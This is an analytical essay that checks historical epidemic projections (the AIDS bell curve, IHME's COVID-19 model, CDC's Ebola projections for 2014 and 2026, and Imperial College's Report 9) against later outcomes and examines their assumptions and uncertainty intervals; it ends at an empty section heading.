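The comparison for 1995 is somewhat unfair because CDC widened its definition of AIDS in 1993, which inflated later counts. But the 1992 count, which predates that change, was still more than five times the projection. The total had already reached 206,392 by the end of 1991, according to CDC's *The Second 100,000 Cases of Acquired Immunodeficiency Syndrome*. The peak also came years later than projected. CancerNetwork reports that 1996 was the first year in which the incidence of AIDS-related illnesses, a measure that allows for the change of definition, did not rise.

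Bregman and Langmuir's criticism of their opponents had some merit. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, had reviewed 13 forecasts in *Aids Forecasting* (1989). The forecasts' best estimates of total cases by the end of 1991 ran from 120,000 to 400,000, and GAO thought 300,000 to 480,000 more realistic. Even if 15% of cases went unreported, the true total was only about 243,000. In a reply to a reader, Langmuir and Bregman (1990) complained that only one of the 13 models had allowed for the epidemic to crest and decline. *Projecting the Number of New AIDS Cases in the U.S* (Bloom and Glied, 1992) later found that back-calculation and extrapolation had both tended to project too many cases, mainly because new infections among gay men had dropped considerably from 1983–85 onwards.

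So growth really was slowing. CDC noticed a change in the middle of 1987 and offered three possible causes: fewer new infections in the early 1980s, the first drug treatments, and slower or less complete reporting. The cause matters because a drug that delays illness postpones cases, while a fall in infections prevents them. Under the normal curve, any slowdown leads to a symmetrical decline, whatever its cause, and Bregman and Langmuir's data happened to stop just as this slowdown began.

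Specialists rejected the projection so quickly that it had little effect on American policy, according to Nishiura, though some later papers cited it as established theory.

### The IHME model

Thirty years later a bell curve reached the White House. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), a research centre at the University of Washington, released a COVID-19 model on 26 March 2020. It had built the model for the university's own hospitals, which needed to know when patients would peak and how many beds and ventilators they would require. The formula for the cumulative death rate was:

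D(t) = (p/2) × [1 + erf(α(t − β))]

D(t) is the share of a population that has died of COVID-19 by day t. The Gaussian error function, erf, is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The final death rate is p, daily deaths peak on day β, and α sets how steeply D(t) rises. If cumulative deaths follow this S-shape, daily deaths follow a normal curve.

Most American states had too few deaths in March to estimate three parameters, so IHME used data from Wuhan, the Chinese city where the pandemic began and the only place with a nearly complete epidemic. For each state, IHME measured the delay in days between the death rate passing 0.31 per million and the government imposing four measures: closing schools, closing non-essential businesses, telling people to stay at home and restricting travel. A day with one measure in force counted as two thirds of a day, a day with two as one third, and a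 day with three or four as zero. The model then used the Wuhan data to convert the delay into the height or date of the state's peak. IHME assumed that states without all four measures would adopt the rest within a week, and that every state would keep them in place.

The first release projected 81,000 American deaths over four months, with a 95% interval of 38,000 to 162,000, and a shortage of 64,000 hospital beds at the peak in the second week of April. By the time of IHME's April preprint, *Forecasting the impact of the first wave of the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020), 13 places had passed their peaks, most of them in Italy and Spain. Projected deaths had fallen to 60,308, with an interval of 34,063 to 140,381, and the projected bed shortage had fallen to about 9,000.

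Deborah Birx, who coordinated the White House response, cited the model at a press briefing on 29 March. President Trump's team then extended its social distancing guidelines to 30 April and, according to Quartz, cited the model as one reason. By late April the administration also appeared to be using the model to decide when to lift restrictions. The model was poorly suited to that decision because every curve assumed that the restrictions would stay.

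### Objections to the model

Jewell, Lewnard and Jewell wrote in *Caution Warranted* (*Annals of Internal Medicine*, April 2020) that the projections came from a statistical model "with no epidemiologic basis". They agreed with IHME that hospitals might be overwhelmed and that distancing was essential. But they thought the model had the same flaw as Farr's law, since many curves fit the early part of an epidemic but give different durations and death tolls. Very few places had complete curves to learn from, and these were a biased sample, because the first places to control an epidemic are probably the best at controlling it. China had imposed its restrictions after only 17 known deaths, and South Korea had tested widely enough to isolate cases early.

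They also objected to the data. Some countries counted only deaths in hospital, and in the Italian city of Bergamo the number of deaths above normal was several times the official COVID-19 toll. A curve keeps its shape if the share of deaths missed stays constant, but reporting usually changes as an epidemic grows. The projections were also unstable. On 27 March the model projected 10,243 deaths for New York, with an upper limit of 26,444. On 30 March it projected 15,546, with an upper limit of 22,255. By 22 June, 31,125 people had died there, according to *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling* (Findl and Suárez, 2021).

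IHME's uncertainty intervals for daily deaths were also flawed, because they widened up to the peak and then narrowed, whereas forecasts normally become less certain further into the future. The first release gave a range of 38,000 to 162,000 US deaths, yet it predicted a single week, more than two months ahead, in which daily deaths would fall below 10.

The model's prediction intervals narrow towards the end of the epidemic, however little anyone knows about it, because every curve the model can fit falls to zero. Suppose a state's daily deaths follow a normal curve with a standard deviation of 10 days, and the peak might be anywhere between 1,000 and 4,000 deaths a day. Thirty days after the peak, a normal curve has fallen to 1.1% of its maximum, so the model predicts between 11 and 44 deaths a day. The range has shrunk from 3,000 deaths a day to 33. The intervals accounted for uncertainty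 about which normal curve was right, but not for the possibility that the epidemic would not follow a normal curve.

Aravkin, who worked on the model at IHME, explains that the first intervals came from the fit itself. From 5 April the team instead measured the model's errors on data not yet used to fit it, and these errors grew with the length of the forecast.

### How the intervals performed

In *Learning as We Go*, Marchant, Samia and colleagues (2020) tested the model's predictions rather than its assumptions. They compared each state's reported deaths with the 95% interval IHME had issued the day before. About 5% of states should fall outside such an interval. The actual shares were 73% on 30 March, 67% on 31 March, 76% on 1 April and 51% on 2 April.

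The errors also changed direction. On 30 March the model was too high for 47% of states and too low for 26%. The next day it was too high for 16% and too low for 51%. Forecasts made closer to the day were often worse. For 1 April, 43% of states fell inside the interval issued three days ahead, 37% inside the one issued two days ahead, and 24% inside the one issued the day before.

Noise in the counts explains some of the misses. States reported deaths in batches, and IHME's first intervals described a smooth underlying curve without allowing for such day-to-day jumps. The intervals were still unusable for a hospital manager, who might reasonably have read them as a range for the next day's deaths.

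After IHME changed its method in early April, its next-day intervals contained the observed value for between 74% and 100% of states for the rest of the month. Marchant and colleagues attribute this to much wider intervals, since the central estimates had not become more accurate. When a major revision in early May narrowed the intervals again, the share dropped to between 23% and 55%.

### The case for the model

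IHME fitted a curve to deaths because it distrusted SIR models and their relatives. Its researchers argued that these models assumed random mixing and implied that 25% to 70% of Americans would catch the virus and that millions would die. In Wuhan, confirmed cases amounted to under 0.5% of the population because the government had locked the city down. IHME's director, Christopher Murray, said that other groups were assuming that people would "live their lives and not change anything". Using deaths also meant that IHME did not have to guess how a new virus spreads or rely on case counts, which depended on how many tests each place carried out.

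Murray was right that behaviour matters, but even the plain SIR model can represent this with a lower transmission rate. IHME itself made an equally strong assumption, that Americans would impose restrictions like Wuhan's and stick to them.

The philosopher Andrew Schroeder argues in *How to Interpret Covid-19 Predictions* (2021) that the IHME model offered a scenario projection, which critics mistook for a forecast. The website's heading read "COVID-19 projections assuming full social distancing through May 2020", and IHME never argued that every state would comply. About 107,000 Americans had died by the end of May, against the 60,000 projected in April. On Schroeder's reading, this doesn't show that the model was wrong. If the model was right, the other 47,000 deaths resulted from weaker measures. He adds that 60,000 was not absurd, since Germany, with about a quarter of the US population,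 had 9,000 deaths in its first wave, equivalent to roughly 36,000 in the United States. He also thinks the White House misused the model by using it to support a short extension of much looser guidelines.

Schroeder, who discloses that he has worked with Murray, accepts that IHME's statements point the other way. Its website referred to forecasting, and Murray answered critics of the model by saying, "We were willing to make a forecast." It was reasonable for the public to take him at his word.

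Even as a scenario projection, the model has two problems that Schroeder's argument doesn't solve. First, it did badly on the next-day test. People who die tomorrow mostly caught the virus weeks ago, so whether a state keeps its schools closed through May cannot explain a wrong prediction for 31 March. Second, the symmetrical curve failed even in places that imposed strict measures. Findl and Suárez report that deaths there fell more slowly than the model had projected, and that Spain, which largely met the condition, had a long, flat peak. The figure of 60,000 might have been achievable, but the method gave little reason to believe it.

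Researchers who applied Farr's law directly did no better. *COVID-19 pandemic and Farr's law* projected that new cases and deaths worldwide would fall significantly by 10 June 2020, but new cases were still rising on that date.

### IHME changes its method

On 17 April, for places with at least 18 days of data, IHME replaced the single normal curve with a weighted sum of 13 normal curves, with peaks spaced two days apart from 12 days before the original peak to 12 days after it. Such a sum can have a flat top or a slow decline. Findl and Suárez show that the new version tracked deaths much better in late April and early May. They compare the model to Kepler's laws, which describe the planets' orbits accurately without explaining them, and argue that such descriptions give a real kind of understanding. But planets keep to the same orbits, while the course of an epidemic changes when people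 go back to work. The sum of curves still falls to zero, so it could not represent a second wave.

IHME stopped relying on curve fitting alone soon afterwards. According to *The disutility of compartmental model forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic*, the original model lasted from 25 March to 29 April 2020. Its successor was a hybrid that estimated death rates and then fitted an SEIR model to them. A third version replaced the bell curves with splines, which have no fixed overall shape. *The Use of System Dynamics Methodology* reports that the hybrid model took account of mobility, testing and changes in distancing rules, so it could project a resurgence if states relaxed those rules. IHME had criticized this kind of model in March, but its own version dropped the assumption Murray had objected to, that behaviour stays constant. Its later projections of more than 500,000 American deaths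 by March 2021 were close to those of other prominent models, according to *The Use and Misuse of Mathematical Modeling for Infectious Disease Policymaking*.

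## Ebola in 2014 and 2026: projecting growth as if nothing would change

In 2014, during the largest Ebola epidemic on record, CDC published a projection that assumed growth would continue at its current pace for almost five months, whereas IHME's first COVID-19 model could only produce epidemics that faded. The CDC projection reached 1.4 million cases in Liberia and Sierra Leone by 20 January 2015. The whole epidemic, which also struck Guinea and lasted into 2016, ended with about 28,000 cases. CDC's June 2026 projections for a new outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) are much harder to judge.

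Ebola spreads through direct contact with the body fluids of people who are ill with it or have died of it. Relatives who nurse a patient or wash a body before burial are at high risk of infection, and health workers can stop an outbreak by isolating patients early and burying the dead safely.

### CDC's spreadsheet

According to *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response* (Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues), CDC's modellers usually had a week or less to answer a question during the epidemic. Their main tool was EbolaResponse, a compartmental model in Microsoft Excel, described in *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014). It moves people day by day from susceptible to infected, incubating, infectious and recovered. In the model, incubation takes 6.3 days on average, and patients are then infectious for six days, including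 any time before a traditional burial.

The number of people a patient infects depends on where the patient is:

| Where the patient is | People infected per day | People infected over six days | Share of Liberian patients, late August 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a hospital or Ebola treatment unit | 0.02 | 0.12 | 10% |
| At home or in the community, with precautions and safe burial | 0.03 | 0.18 | 8% |
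| At home without effective isolation | 0.3 | 1.8 | 82% |

Weighting the third column by the fourth gives an average of 1.5 new infections per case. With about ten days between one infection and the next, cases double roughly every 17 days, within the 15 to 20 days that CDC reported for Liberia. Sierra Leone's cases were doubling every 30 to 40 days.

The modellers chose these values by adjusting the share of patients in each row, the daily risks and the number of cases arriving from elsewhere until the model's curve ran close to the reported one, judging the fit by eye. For 28 August the model gave 1,552 cases in Liberia, against 1,550 reported, and 1,112 in Sierra Leone, against 1,117. But with so many inputs to adjust, a close fit was almost guaranteed, and it is weak evidence that any single input was right. Estimates from earlier outbreaks for patients at home without isolation differed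 widely, at 1.8 infections per case in the DRC and 0.1 in Uganda.

The current growth rate was much easier to estimate, and a short forecast depends on little else. Meltzer and colleagues checked the model against case counts from about two weeks after their data ended. Its estimates were 9% too high for Liberia and 7% too low for Sierra Leone.

### The correction for missing cases

Everyone involved believed that health workers were missing many cases. To estimate how many, CDC's modellers compared two figures for the number of Ebola beds in use in Liberia on 28 August. The model, fitted to reported cases, gave 143, while experts who knew the treatment units estimated 320. The modellers concluded from the gap that there were more cases than reported, and settled on a correction factor of 2.5.

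The ratio of 320 to 143 is only 2.2. With the factor of 2.5, the model gives 367 beds, somewhat more than the experts counted. A bigger weakness is that the figure of 143 depends on how many patients go to hospital and how long they stay, and CDC took those assumptions from a 2011 study of an outbreak in Uganda. If Liberian patients stayed twice as long, most of the gap would disappear even if no cases had been missed. The error could also go the other way, because full units were turning patients away, and neither bed count included those patients. CDC then applied the Liberian factor to Sierra Leone as well.

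By January 2015, CDC had lowered the factor to 1.5 for Liberia and 2.0 for Sierra Leone and Guinea. It based the new values on the judgement of officials in the three countries about how well reporting was working, not on bed counts.

### How the model reached 1.4 million

The model projected about 8,000 cases in the two countries by 30 September 2014, or 21,000 with the correction. By 20 January 2015, it projected 550,000, or 1.4 million with the correction. Meltzer and colleagues stated that these figures assumed that nobody added any interventions and that communities did not change their behaviour, for example by giving up unsafe burials.

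Nearly all of the 550,000 projected cases were in Liberia. The model projected only about 7,600 cases in Sierra Leone for late December, and growth there was slower, so Liberia must have supplied more than 500,000 of the January total. With the correction, that comes to nearly a third of Liberia's 4.3 million people. The model had a term that slowed transmission as the susceptible population shrank, but according to the modellers it made little difference until 40% or 50% of the population had caught the disease. The model also assumed that the whole country mixed evenly. As a result, projected cases doubled at a nearly constant rate throughout.

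When cases are assumed to keep doubling for that long, the projected total is extremely sensitive to the doubling time. Liberia had 1,550 reported cases on 28 August. If cases doubled every 20 days, it would have had about 100,000 by 27 December, and if they doubled every 15 days, about 420,000. Both doubling times are within CDC's estimate.

CDC's *Updating the Estimates of the Future Number of Cases* (2015) compared the original figures with the reported totals for 27 December. These are the figures without the correction:

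| Country | Projected cases by 27 December 2014 | Reported cases |
|---|---|---|
| Liberia | about 226,000 | 8,012 |
| Sierra Leone | about 7,600 | 9,409 |

The Liberian projection was 28 times too high. Before the end of 2014, Declan Butler criticized the models in *Nature* for overestimating the epidemic. Meltzer and colleagues had already given a good reason to doubt their own headline figure. Among the limitations in their September report, they wrote that contacts and burial practices might change and that it might be better to limit projections to about three months. The January figure was for almost five months ahead.

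### Can CDC's defence be tested?

CDC replied that people had misread the figure. Its *Questions and Answers* (2015) explained that the September estimates showed what could happen if nobody acted to slow the spread, and that many people had since acted. In their later review, Meltzer and colleagues called the estimates a worst case that the world had acted to prevent. They report that the projections helped lead CDC and the US government to recommend a rapid increase in aid, and that by March 2015 ten countries had supplied about $2.2 billion, nearly half of it from the United States.

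The first part of this defence is true. The September report stated the condition and said that the higher projections would become "very unlikely" as promised aid arrived. Its authors therefore did not believe the figure as a forecast.

The dates make it harder to accept the claim that, in Liberia, the figure prompted the aid that made it wrong. CDC published the projection on 26 September. It later reported that weekly cases in Liberia had peaked at about 600 in mid-September, and most of those patients had caught the virus at least a week earlier. Transmission had therefore stopped growing before the public saw the figure and before any aid it prompted could have arrived. According to the September report, the US government and international organizations had also already announced their commitments. CDC's modellers were supplying estimates within the government from early September, so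 their work may have influenced decisions before publication. But the only evidence of that influence is their own account, which also lists a United Nations assessment of needs as a reason for the aid.

Something else must have turned the Liberian epidemic. Treatment units, safe burials and campaigns already under way may have done it, and so may ordinary Liberians who, out of fear, stopped touching the sick and the dead. CDC credits both its partners' interventions and "significant behavioral change". Either way, the assumption that nothing would change failed, so the missed projection doesn't prove that the model was wrong about what would have happened if nobody had reacted. But a projection that assumes people will watch their neighbours die for five months and change nothing doesn't help much in deciding what to build.

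Sierra Leone is a more awkward case for CDC, because the reported total was 24% above the projection. A worst-case projection should exceed the actual total, especially when aid is on its way. Better reporting could explain the difference. If health workers were finding 40% of cases in August and half by December, as CDC's correction factors imply, then 7,600 projected cases would appear in the reports as 9,500, almost exactly the number recorded. But that would mean that Sierra Leone suffered the full "worst case" despite the response. Alternatively, transmission may have worsened after August, in which case the assumption that nothing would change was too optimistic.

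The model can't show why cases fell either. When CDC updated it in January 2015, the modellers kept the daily risks from September and changed the share of patients in each category until the curve matched the new case counts. Any fall in cases would therefore appear in the model as more isolation, whatever the cause. A test would need isolation rates measured independently of the model in each county, for example from the records of treatment units and burial teams.

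The January update also projected 8,400 cases in Liberia, 15,700 in Sierra Leone and 5,500 in Guinea by 20 March 2015, or 29,600 altogether before any correction. That is slightly more than the entire epidemic eventually produced, so the projections were still too high, but the error was now small. They covered less than three months and started from an epidemic that had slowed.

### The result that survived

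The September report also found that the epidemic would shrink and eventually end if about 70% of patients were in treatment units, or in settings with precautions and safe burials. This result doesn't depend on the 1.4 million projection and is much better supported.

CDC's first scenario reached 70% with 25% of patients in treatment units and 45% in safer community settings, leaving 30% at home without isolation. Each case then infects 0.65 others. That is close to the reciprocal of 1.5, so cases fall about as fast as they had been rising, as Meltzer and colleagues reported. The epidemic stops growing once just under half of patients are in treatment units or safer community settings. The 70% target therefore left a margin, and would be enough even if each unisolated patient infected almost three people instead of 1.8.

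The 70% depends on how fast cases are growing and how well isolation works, not on the number of cases, so the 2.5 doesn't affect it. A steady rate of under-reporting leaves the growth rate unchanged. If health workers were finding a larger share of cases each week, true growth was slower than it looked, and isolating a smaller share of patients would have been enough. The 70% is also less sensitive than the total to errors in the growth rate, which compound over months in the total but enter the 70% only once.

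A second result from the same report also held up fairly well. Each 30-day delay in starting to expand isolation roughly tripled the peak number of daily cases, from 1,335 to 4,178 with one month's delay and to more than 10,000 with two. The absolute numbers are as doubtful as the 550,000 figure, but the tripling follows directly from the growth rate, and officials needed to know it when deciding whether to hurry.

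Later events are consistent with the 70% result but don't prove it. CDC estimated that between 23 September and 31 October about 20% of Liberian patients were in treatment units and another 35% in safer community settings. With those shares, the spreadsheet gives 0.9 infections per case and a slow decline. Weekly cases did fall, to between 100 and 150 by the end of December. If CDC worked out those shares from the case counts, as it did in January, the agreement is partly circular.

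The 70% is also harder to reach than it sounds. The modellers assumed that many patients without isolation would eventually reach a hospital, but too late to reduce the number of people they infected. A country could therefore have most of its patients in beds and still fall short. The modellers also did not consider whether anyone could build and staff the units in time.

### The Bundibugyo projections of June 2026

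On 15 May 2026 the health ministries of the DRC and Uganda declared outbreaks of Bundibugyo virus, which is related to the virus that caused the West African epidemic and has no approved vaccine or drug. Within three weeks, CDC published its projections in *Modeled Scenario Projections for the Ebola Disease Outbreak Caused by Bundibugyo Virus* (Mooring, Koval and colleagues, 2026).

The team used a branching process, in which each case infects a random number of others, instead of a spreadsheet. Every simulated outbreak began with one person who caught the virus from an animal. To match the real outbreak, they kept only simulations in which the first death came by 24 April and deaths reached an assumed total by 24 May. They ran simulations until 500 met both conditions. Since nobody knew the real death toll, they repeated this for totals of 50, 100 and 200. The DRC had reported 10 confirmed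 and 223 suspected deaths by 24 May.

From 24 May the model isolated a fixed share of patients, on average two days after their symptoms began, and isolated patients infected nobody. The team tried shares of 20%, 50%, 70% and 95% and ran each simulation to 22 August. With 50 deaths as the starting point, the results were:

| Patients isolated | Simulations with at least 20,000 cases | Simulations with at least 4,000 deaths |
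|---|---|---|
| 20% | 65% | 69% |
| 50% | 17% | 22% |
| 70% | 1% | 3% |

At 70% isolation, 94% of simulations stayed under 10,000 cases, and at 95% isolation all of them did. But when the starting point was 200 deaths by 24 May, 42% of simulations passed 10,000 cases even at 70% isolation.

The 2026 projections were a clear improvement on those of 2014. They covered several conditions instead of one, attached a probability to each, and stopped after 90 days. The condition also reached the public through NPR's *CDC report* (2026), which led with 20,000 cases but then quoted a CDC official explaining that this figure assumed only 20% isolation.

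The model still left out any change in people's behaviour, such as avoiding the sick, and its basic reproduction number R0 was largely an assumption. The median R0 in the accepted simulations was 2.51, almost identical to the value the team had taken from earlier Ebola outbreaks. The death counts barely constrained R0, because fifty deaths by late May could come from a fast outbreak that began in March or a slow one that began in January, and the simulations included both.

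### Why the outcome doesn't settle it

By 22 August, the last day of the projections, the DRC had recorded 5,514 confirmed cases and 2,642 deaths, according to *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026) from ESCMID, a European society of infection specialists. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives a total of 5,794 cases on 26 August. At first sight, the 20% scenario was far too pessimistic and the 70% scenario was about right.

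But the model counts everyone who falls ill, and the reports count only people with a positive laboratory test. If the true number of cases was 1.8 times the confirmed number, the outbreak had passed 10,000 cases by 22 August. If it was 3.6 times, the outbreak had passed 20,000. ECDC's *Overview of available modelling evidence to inform the scale and potential spread* (2026), from the European Union's disease agency, reviews several estimates of this multiple, which varied widely. Imperial College London estimated that by mid-May there had been 1.2 to 2.4 infections for every reported case. Epiforecasts, a group that includes modellers at the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, estimated 3.0 to 10.2 for every confirmed case on 13 June. If the June range still held in August, the true total was between 16,500 and 56,000. It probably didn't hold, because testing usually improves,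 but nobody measured the multiple in August.

The number of cases can also be estimated from deaths. In *Estimated Transmissibility and Case Fatality Rate of Bundibugyo Virus, Uganda, 2007*, de Padua and Akhmetzhanov (2026) reanalysed the first known outbreak of this virus and estimated a case fatality rate of about 31% before control measures began. At that rate, 2,642 deaths would mean about 8,400 cases, before allowing for unconfirmed deaths or patients who were still ill. The deaths also fit the 70% scenario worse than the cases do, because only one in ten of its simulations reached 2,000 deaths. Either fewer patients were in isolation or the outbreak was already larger in May than the model's 50 deaths implied.

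Nobody knows the isolation rate either. ESCMID describes case detection and contact tracing as incomplete, with many cases outside any known chain of transmission. Later in the year, 335 of the 512 deaths reported between 21 October and 3 November happened in communities rather than treatment centres, according to WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026). This roughly suggests that well under half of fatal cases were effectively isolated, but deaths underrepresent isolated cases because people who reach treatment are more likely to survive. Many who did reach a centre presumably got there more than two days after falling ill. The real response can't be matched to any one of CDC's four scenarios, and without a match the projections can't be clearly shown to be wrong.

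One of CDC's warnings did come true. Mooring and colleagues had written that with low isolation the outbreak could become the second largest in history within three months. When the three months ended, it was the second largest by confirmed cases, according to ESCMID. The 2018–2020 outbreak in the same region, which previously ranked second, had about 3,400 cases.

### How infectious is the virus?

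ECDC's main objection was that an R0 of 2.51 is high. An earlier outbreak of the same virus, in the DRC in 2012, had an estimated R0 of 1.37 (95% interval 0.85 to 2.02). ECDC also noted that the projections left out behaviour change, and concluded that they might overestimate the number of infections. The later analysis by de Padua and Akhmetzhanov is consistent with this criticism. They estimate that each case in Uganda in 2007 infected 1.55 others before control measures (interval 1.02 to 2.36) and 0.50 afterwards.

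The difference matters enormously for policy. If isolation were perfect and immediate, isolating a share f of patients would reduce R0 to R0 × (1 − f), and the outbreak would shrink once f exceeded 1 − 1/R0. This is the same formula as for the herd immunity threshold. In practice patients infect people before anyone isolates them. Suppose, as in the 2014 spreadsheet, that they are equally infectious for six days, and that isolation begins after two. A third of transmission then happens anyway, and the required share rises by half:

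| Source of the estimate | R0 | Isolation needed if immediate | Isolation needed after a two-day delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRC, 2012 | 1.37 | 27% | 41% |
| Uganda, 2007 | 1.55 | 35% | 53% |
| CDC's median for 2026 | 2.51 | 60% | 90% |

The last column is probably too high, because Ebola patients carry more virus as the illness advances, so less of their transmission happens in the first two days. Still, 70% isolation might be more than enough for a virus like the one in the first row and barely enough for the one in CDC's model. With an R0 of 1.37, even CDC's "poor" scenario of 20% isolation could leave each case infecting only 1.1 others on average, and the outbreak would hardly grow.

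It grew more than that. The DRC confirmed about 42 cases a day between 13 June and 14 July, and 88 a day between then and 22 August. With ten days between one infection and the next, that growth means each case was infecting about 1.2 others while the response was under way. If R0 was 1.37, isolation, safe burials and people's own caution had together cut transmission by only a tenth, and if it was 2.51, they had halved it. An R0 of 1.8, well inside the interval from the 2012 outbreak, is at least as believable and would mean a cut of about 30%. Better testing could have produced part of the increase, in which case each case was infecting fewer than 1.2 others and the cuts in transmission were larger.

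So ECDC was probably right that 2.51 was on the high side, although 1.37 looks too low. Case counts alone can't show which of the remaining values is right, because a more infectious virus with better isolation produces the same curve as a less infectious one with worse isolation. ECDC made the more general point that many combinations of values fit the observations. Epiforecasts' range for R0 in this outbreak, 1.29 to 3.06, covers nearly every R0 in the table.

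### Projections that assumed continued slowing

At least one 2026 projection did not assume steady growth. In *Rapid Geographic Expansion, Decelerating Growth, and Six-Month Scenario Projections*, Mwenebitu, Areda and colleagues (2026) noted that the outbreak's doubling time had lengthened from a few days in May to four weeks by mid-July. They fitted several S-shaped curves to 21 official case totals up to 14 July, when the total was 2,073, and extended the curves to 14 January 2027. This is the kind of curve fitting that failed for AIDS, applied here to cumulative cases.

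Their logistic curve, in which growth slows at the same pace as it sped up, levelled off at 2,435 cases. Their Gompertz curve, in which growth slows earlier and takes longer to level off, gave 3,508 cases, with a 95% range of 3,049 to 4,110. The third scenario was a straight line that added 47.6 cases a day, the average for early July, and reached 10,839.

By 22 August the outbreak had passed both curves' January totals and was well above the straight line, which projected about 3,900 cases for that date. It passed the line's January total in early November, and by 2 December WHO had counted 12,550 confirmed cases and 6,209 deaths. Every scenario was too low, and the two curves had already failed by the time the journal article appeared on 6 October.

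Mwenebitu and colleagues reported most of the warning signs themselves. When they refitted the Gompertz curve to earlier data, it fell short of the July total all four times, by 6% to 27%. A more flexible curve, with its shape left free, fitted the same points better and levelled off above 24,000. They concluded that the data could not identify the final size. The 95% range of 3,049 to 4,110 allowed only for scatter around the chosen curve, the same defect that made IHME's early intervals too narrow.

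After August the outbreak followed neither pattern. The DRC confirmed about 71 cases a day from late August to early November and 65 a day over the next month. ABC News' *Experts warn of wider spread as Ebola outbreak reaches plateau* (2026) reported the 10,000th case in late October. When the number of new cases stays level, each case is infecting about one other person. In CDC's model that happens only if isolation stays almost exactly at the threshold for three months, which would be an odd coincidence. More likely, communities and health workers respond when local cases rise and ease off when they fall, or outbreaks fade in some health zones while others begin. On 2 December WHO listed active transmission in 44 of the 69 affected zones. Neither a model with fixed isolation nor a national curve can represent these local changes.

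## Imperial College's Report 9 and the March 2020 lockdown decision

On 16 March 2020, a team at Imperial College London projected that COVID-19 would kill 510,000 people in Great Britain if nobody did anything to stop it. The figure came from a simulation of the whole country and appeared in *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon et al., 2020), usually called Report 9. One week after the report came out, the British government ordered people to stay at home. Critics have since attacked both the simulation program and its assumption that people would carry on as normal.

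### What CovidSim simulates

The program, CovidSim, is an individual-based simulation that Neil Ferguson's group adapted from its earlier work on pandemic influenza. It places simulated people on a map of population density, groups them into households that match the census, and assigns them to schools and workplaces at realistic commuting distances. An infectious person can pass on the virus at home, school or work, or in the wider community. In the community, the chance of meeting someone depends on how far away they live. About a third of the simulated transmission happens in households, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third in the community.

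Report 9 kept some of the flu model's settings. It set contacts in schools at twice the rate elsewhere because that reproduced the share of children who had caught flu in past pandemics. It also assumed that children spread the new virus as much as adults did, although nobody yet knew whether they did.

The model's main inputs about the virus came from China. Ferguson and colleagues took an R0 of 2.4 from the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan and also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6. They put the average time between one infection and the next at 6.5 days. The infection fatality rate, the share of infected people who die, was 0.9% for the British population, with a 95% interval of 0.4% to 1.4%. It ranged from 0.002% for children under 10 to 9.3% for people over 80. They assumed that 4.4% of infected people would need a hospital bed, that 30% of those would need critical care, and that half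 of the critical care patients would die.

### The half million by hand

In Report 9's simulation, 81% of the population catches the virus if there are no control measures and people do not change their behaviour. In Great Britain, which had about 65 million people, that is 53 million infections. The team had calculated that 0.9% of infected people there would die, which gives about 474,000 deaths. The simulation's figure is about 510,000, only 8% higher. The same calculation for 330 million Americans gives 2.4 million deaths. The simulation's figure is lower, at 2.2 million, partly because Americans are younger on average than the British.

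Even the estimate that 81% of people would be infected hardly needs a simulation. For an R0 of 2.4, the final-size equation gives 88%, which would mean about 514,000 British deaths. This is close to the report's 510,000 partly by luck, since the simulated epidemic infects fewer people than a well-mixed one. But anyone with a calculator could have used the same R0 and infection fatality ratio to estimate roughly half a million deaths.

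The projected number of deaths depends most on the fatality rate. In the simulation, raising R0 from 2.0 to 2.6 increases deaths from 410,000 to 550,000, while raising the fatality rate from the bottom to the top of its 95% interval increases them from about 230,000 to 790,000. The details of schools and commuting affect the total far less than either, so faults in the code were never a promising reason to reject the headline estimate.

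*When the Best Pandemic Models are the Simplest* argues more broadly that little is gained by using more complex models to set policy. This is right about Report 9's headline result but less convincing about the report as a whole, because the simulation was meant to compare measures such as closing schools and quarantining households, which the final-size equation can't do.

### Mitigation or suppression

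Ferguson and colleagues compared two strategies. Mitigation slows the epidemic, but each case still infects more than one other person on average, so immunity builds up and eventually ends the epidemic. Suppression reduces transmission so that each case infects fewer than one other person on average, and it has to continue until a vaccine is available.

Report 9 built its mitigation and suppression strategies from five measures, each with assumed effects. For household quarantine, it assumed that half of households would comply when somebody fell ill, and that those households would have 75% fewer contacts in the community and twice as many at home. It described such assumptions as plausible and mostly pessimistic.

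In Report 9's simulations, the best mitigation policy combined isolation of cases, household quarantine and social distancing for people over 70. It cut deaths by about half and peak demand for critical care by two thirds, but still left around 250,000 deaths and a need for at least eight times as many critical care beds as hospitals could provide. This result, more than the projection of 510,000 deaths without controls, was the argument for suppression, because the British government was choosing between kinds of control.

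Report 9's conclusion about beds, like its headline result, can be checked with simple arithmetic. Great Britain could provide at most about 5,000 critical care beds. With the report's assumed stay of 10 days, hospitals could admit 500 new patients a day. If 1.3% of infections lead to critical care, that allows about 38,000 infections a day. At that rate, infecting 53 million people would take almost four years.

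Ferguson and colleagues wrote that they had reached this conclusion about Britain only in the previous few days. Data from early patients in Italy and Britain had doubled the estimate of how many people would need critical care, and the National Health Service had become more certain about the limits of its hospital capacity. Yet even with the old estimate, the best mitigation policy would have needed at least four times the available beds.

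For suppression, they simulated a rule that switched social distancing and school closures on when weekly critical care cases passed a threshold and off when cases fell to a quarter of it. They ran thresholds from 60 to 400 cases a week for two years:

| R0 | Deaths with no measures | Deaths with case isolation, household quarantine and distancing | Deaths with school and university closures added |
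|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 410,000 | 44,000–47,000 | 5,600–26,000 |
| 2.2 | 460,000 | 61,000–68,000 | 6,900–31,000 |
| 2.4 | 510,000 | 85,000–98,000 | 8,700–39,000 |
| 2.6 | 550,000 | 110,000–120,000 | 12,000–48,000 |

The figures in the column for no measures vary by about a third, and those in the last column, for suppression, by a factor of more than eight. An uncontrolled epidemic runs until it has infected most people, whether it grows quickly or slowly. Under suppression, the total depends on how many people have the virus when the measures begin. If infections double every five days, a week's delay multiplies them by 2.6, and if they double every three days, by 5. The suppression figures were therefore much weaker than the figures for no measures, although the simulation's detail was supposed to be most useful for suppression.

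### Rerunning the program

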